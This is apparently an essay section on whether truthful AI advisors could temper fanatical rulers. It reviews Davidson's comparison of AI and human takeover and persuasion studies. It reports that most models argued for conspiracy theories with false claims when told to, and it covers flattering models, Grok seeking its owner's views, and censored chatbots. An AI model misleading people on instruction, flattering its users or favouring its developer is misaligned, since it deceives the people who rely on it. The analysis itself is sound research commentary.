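Another objection is that an AI might seize power for itself, which could be worse than rule by either kind of human. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson tentatively concludes the opposite. He expects AI systems to be kinder than people on average, because developers train them to be helpful and honest, whereas evolution often favored selfishness. He accepts that an AI that seized power would probably be worse than the average AI, since its training must have failed in some way. But a human who seized power would also be worse than the average person, and more likely to have dark traits. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to harm others out of sadism or revenge.

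Several commenters on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed. One pointed out that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction without caring. Others expected future training to reward success at tasks more than kindness, a problem Davidson acknowledges. Much of the disagreement depends on whether extinction is worse than survival under a cruel ruler. Anyone who thinks endless torture is worse than extinction has reason to fear a sadist or a retributive fanatic more than an indifferent AI.

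Davidson also sees a reason for hope about human rulers, because many bad people hurt others to get something, and a ruler with secure power and plenty of everything would have less reason to do so. Leopold might have been less cruel, since he would not have needed forced labour if machines could collect his rubber. A conqueror like Genghis Khan, with his power secure, would have had no more cities to frighten into surrender. Security and plenty would not make a sadist or a retributive fanatic less cruel, because neither hurts people only to get something else.

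## Whether truthful AI advisors could weaken a fanatic's beliefs

Evidence might soften a fanatic, though security and wealth would not. Fanatical doctrines rest partly on factual claims, and many of those claims are false. Hitler wanted to be rid of the Jews partly because he believed they had caused Germany's defeat in 1918. If an AI system he trusted had convinced him that they had not, he would have lost one of his reasons.

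A sadist wants to hurt people for its own sake, not because he thinks their pain will improve the harvest or save the nation, so no fact could take away his reason. Truthful advisors would therefore help only against fanaticism. A ruler who was both fanatical and sadistic might stop believing in the enemies his doctrine named and still want victims.

### What an advisor could check

Some of a fanatic's premises are easy to test. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials made peasants plant seedlings very close together, on the theory that plants of the same species do not compete. A trial on one field would have refuted this in a season. The claim that Jews betrayed Germany in 1918 takes longer to check, but the records are clear. At the end of September 1918, the German commanders Hindenburg and Ludendorff told the Kaiser that they needed an armistice at once. About 100,000 Jews served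 in the German forces, and some 12,000 of them died.

Claims about hidden saboteurs are much harder to refute. An advisor might show that one engineer was at home when a pump failed, but could not show that there are no saboteurs anywhere. Some plots are also real, such as the July 1944 attempt to kill Hitler, so an honest advisor could not put the probability of a plot at zero.

A ruler may kill a suspect even if he thinks the suspect is probably innocent. Yezhov, who ran Stalin's Terror, reportedly said it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape. Taken literally, this means that sparing a spy is ten times as bad as punishing an innocent person. If p is the chance that a suspect is a spy, the expected harm is 10p from sparing him and 1 − p from punishing him. Punishment looks better whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so an advisor who lowered Yezhov's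 estimate from 80 per cent to 50 would not have changed his decision.

Moral and religious premises cannot be tested. No observation could show, for example, whether unbelievers deserve torment. A religious doctrine may still include some checkable claims, for instance about what medieval jurists wrote or when the Mahdi will come.

Most doctrines combine all these kinds of premise. A Nazi could give up the story about 1918 and still believe that Jews secretly controlled foreign governments, or that races must fight and the stronger one deserves to win.

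### Arguing with believers

Much of the hope for AI advisors comes from an experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated how true they thought the theory was from 0 to 100. Some then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against the theory using evidence. Others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 per cent.

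*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent. The effect was still present two months later and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own.

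To find out which part of the conversation changed people's minds, the same researchers altered one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 Americans (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them, calling the conversation a debate, and halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference. But when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points instead of 10.9. A single message tailored to the participant's belief had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, so a ruler might only need to read what his advisor wrote. These experiments could detect only large differences, however, so warmth or trust may still matter somewhat.

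The average participant remained a believer. In the second of these experiments, average belief fell from about 81 to 66, which still means "probably true". About 23 per cent of those who began above the midpoint ended below it. The effect was 9.8 points for theories that participants called very important to their worldview and 14.7 points for other theories, although that difference could be due to chance. Presumably few participants had built their lives on their theory as Hitler did on his.

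*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports the experiment on beliefs closest to Nazi doctrine. The researchers recruited 1,224 Americans who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Talking to the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced their belief by 13 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and about half of the effect remained a month later. Talking to the model also worked much better than simply telling people that they believed a dangerous conspiracy theory.

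The effect was weaker among the most antisemitic participants, and on average the conversations did not make people view Jews more favourably. But among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, those who argued with the AI about their theory were afterwards about 7 points warmer towards Jews on a 100-point scale than those who had the unrelated conversation. This is some evidence that false beliefs help to sustain hatred, but for many people the beliefs and the hatred seem only loosely connected. A ruler who already hated Jews could also look for a new accusation when he stopped believing an old one.

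Other evidence on committed believers is more hopeful. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. The strongest initial beliefs weakened the most, though they also had the most room to weaken.

The best evidence on beliefs about hidden enemies comes from conspiracy theories about events so recent that there are few facts to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could reduce belief in such theories within days of the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the September 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Discussing the theory with the AI lowered belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation did, roughly half the usual effect. In the Trump experiment,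 the AI argued less from facts than usual and more often urged caution and asked people to reflect.

An advisor could have told Stalin, too, that a lack of evidence does not prove a cover-up. But a 7-point fall would still leave a man 80 per cent sure of a plot far above Yezhov's threshold. The conversations in the Kirk experiment also had no effect on support for political violence, although that support was already low.

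### Arguing for falsehoods

AI can also persuade people of false claims. In the experiments reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told an AI to argue either for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

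| Model | Told to argue against | Told to argue for | Share of claims that were false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

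The exception was GPT-5.2, which usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it. People who talked to it in that condition believed the theory 14 points less afterward. Developers can therefore build a capable model that resists orders to mislead, but most models in this study followed such orders. Even when limited to accurate claims, GPT-4o could mislead people slightly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

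Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. Correcting the AI's false claims afterwards more than reversed their effect. But participants rated the misleading AI's arguments more highly and found it less adversarial, so a ruler might well prefer a dishonest advisor to an honest one.

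Efforts to make AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models were most persuasive when told to give plenty of facts and evidence, but under that instruction only 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. An advisor could therefore be honest without losing much influence, but developers who train a model only to win arguments may get a less honest one.

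### A ruler is not a volunteer

The participants in these experiments did not choose the AI or control its training, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked does not have to admit to any crime, but if Stalin had accepted that the saboteurs were imaginary, he would also have had to accept that he had killed hundreds of thousands of innocent people.

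Rulers have had truthful advisors before. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov criticised Lysenko's theories, and the Soviet police arrested him in 1940. He died in prison three years later. An AI has no family or career to threaten, so it would not need to distort its reports as Mao's provincial officials did. It could have compared the officials' harvest claims with satellite images and told Mao that the granaries were empty. But if Mao disliked the answer, he could have threatened the AI's engineers and ordered them to change the model.

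A ruler might not need to give the order. In Kershaw's account, Nazi officials competed to do what they thought Hitler wanted. Engineers could do the same by training a model on official histories, and the ruler would then read his own propaganda in the answers of a machine he believed to be impartial. In July 2025, users of Grok 4 found that it sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, whose company had built it, before answering contentious questions. The company said it had not intended this and changed the model's instructions.

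Models can learn to flatter even if their developers have no political motive, because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had become excessively flattering, and said it had relied too much on users' immediate reactions. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models whose users kept repeating a false statement. Depending on the model, 0.08 to 12.3 per cent of replies affirmed the statement. The best model almost never affirmed it, so flattery is not inevitable, but a test with ordinary users does not show what a model would do if its developers had trained it to please one man.

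A ruler might also fail to notice that his AI advisor was wrong. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when its information is badly wrong. Tools for checking the chatbot's answers made users more sceptical, but such tools help only people who want to check.

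Some states already require political conformity from AI. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the killings in Beijing in June 1989. A US government testing centre reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre works for a rival government, but anyone can observe the chatbot's refusals. If developers can make a model avoid discussing a well-documented massacre, a fanatical government could probably have a model made to defend the government's theory of history.

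Truthful AI might do more good by advising the people a ruler depends on than by advising the ruler. In the hypothetical massacre that needed the cooperation of 60 of 100 police chiefs, 50 took part only because they believed a minority was planning an uprising. Truthful AI advisors might have changed enough of their minds to stop the massacre, even if the president ignored his own advisor. But the president could try to prevent this through censorship, and he would not need the chiefs' cooperation if he had already replaced them with AI.

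An honest AI advisor could even make a fanatic more dangerous if he accepted its advice about seeds, factories and weapons but ignored its information about his enemies. Better harvests would have saved millions of lives in Mao's China, but they would also help a ruler feed an invading army.

### Changing moral views

AI can shift some moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view. Ratings moved in the direction it argued for, from 3.2 to 4.4 when it was strict and from 7.5 to 7.1 when it was lenient. They had not moved back two weeks later. The chatbot's effect on how much punishment people wanted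 was small and inconsistent.

This is weak evidence that an advisor could talk a fanatic out of wanting to torment unbelievers, because the acts were ordinary wrongs that few people feel strongly about. The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. The same people also discussed other acts with a neutral chatbot, but that comparison helps little because the average rating of those acts was already near the middle. Even if the effect is real, the chatbot pushed in whichever direction its designers chose, so a fanatic's engineers could use the same method to make people harsher.

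Appeals to values can also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss military spending with chatbots that gave the same facts but stressed different values. Over half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot favouring higher spending became more committed to their original position, as did a third of the conservatives who talked to the one favouring cuts. The study was small and covered one issue. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that telling a model to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. AI seems to persuade mainly with facts, which are least useful against a purely moral premise.

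### What a fanatic would want after ideal reflection

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics might still endorse their values after thinking them through with all the relevant facts, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning. Some philosophers hope that such reflection would improve people's values, but it has to start from what a person already cares about. If someone's most basic value is that God's enemies must suffer, he can become consistent by giving up any mercy that conflicts with it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a Caligula who wants only to make others suffer and is entirely coherent about it, so more thinking would not show him any mistake.

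The strongest reply is that most fanatics, unlike this Caligula, think something outside themselves justifies their cruelty. A man who wants unbelievers to burn because God commands it relies on claims about God and the origin of a scripture. If those claims are false and he came to know it, his own values would require him to stop. He would also learn that he might have been just as certain of a rival creed if he had been born elsewhere. Duch tortured for a party he thought was right, and he apparently harmed nobody after he lost that faith.

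The reply works less well when the doctrine is no longer the only reason for the hatred. Someone may get a belief in punishment from his religion and keep it after losing his faith, and many people in mostly non-religious China told Althaus et al. that they would create a hell. The reply may also fail if the facts can't settle whether God exists.

The effect on a fanatic depends on what counts as ideal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Knowing more would threaten a fanatic's doctrine, but becoming the person he wishes to be could make him more devout. He might also refuse to examine his values at all. Katsafanas's fanatic feels defiled by even considering a trade against his sacred values, so he would probably see an AI that offered to examine them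 as a tempter. If he controlled the AI, he could forbid it to try.
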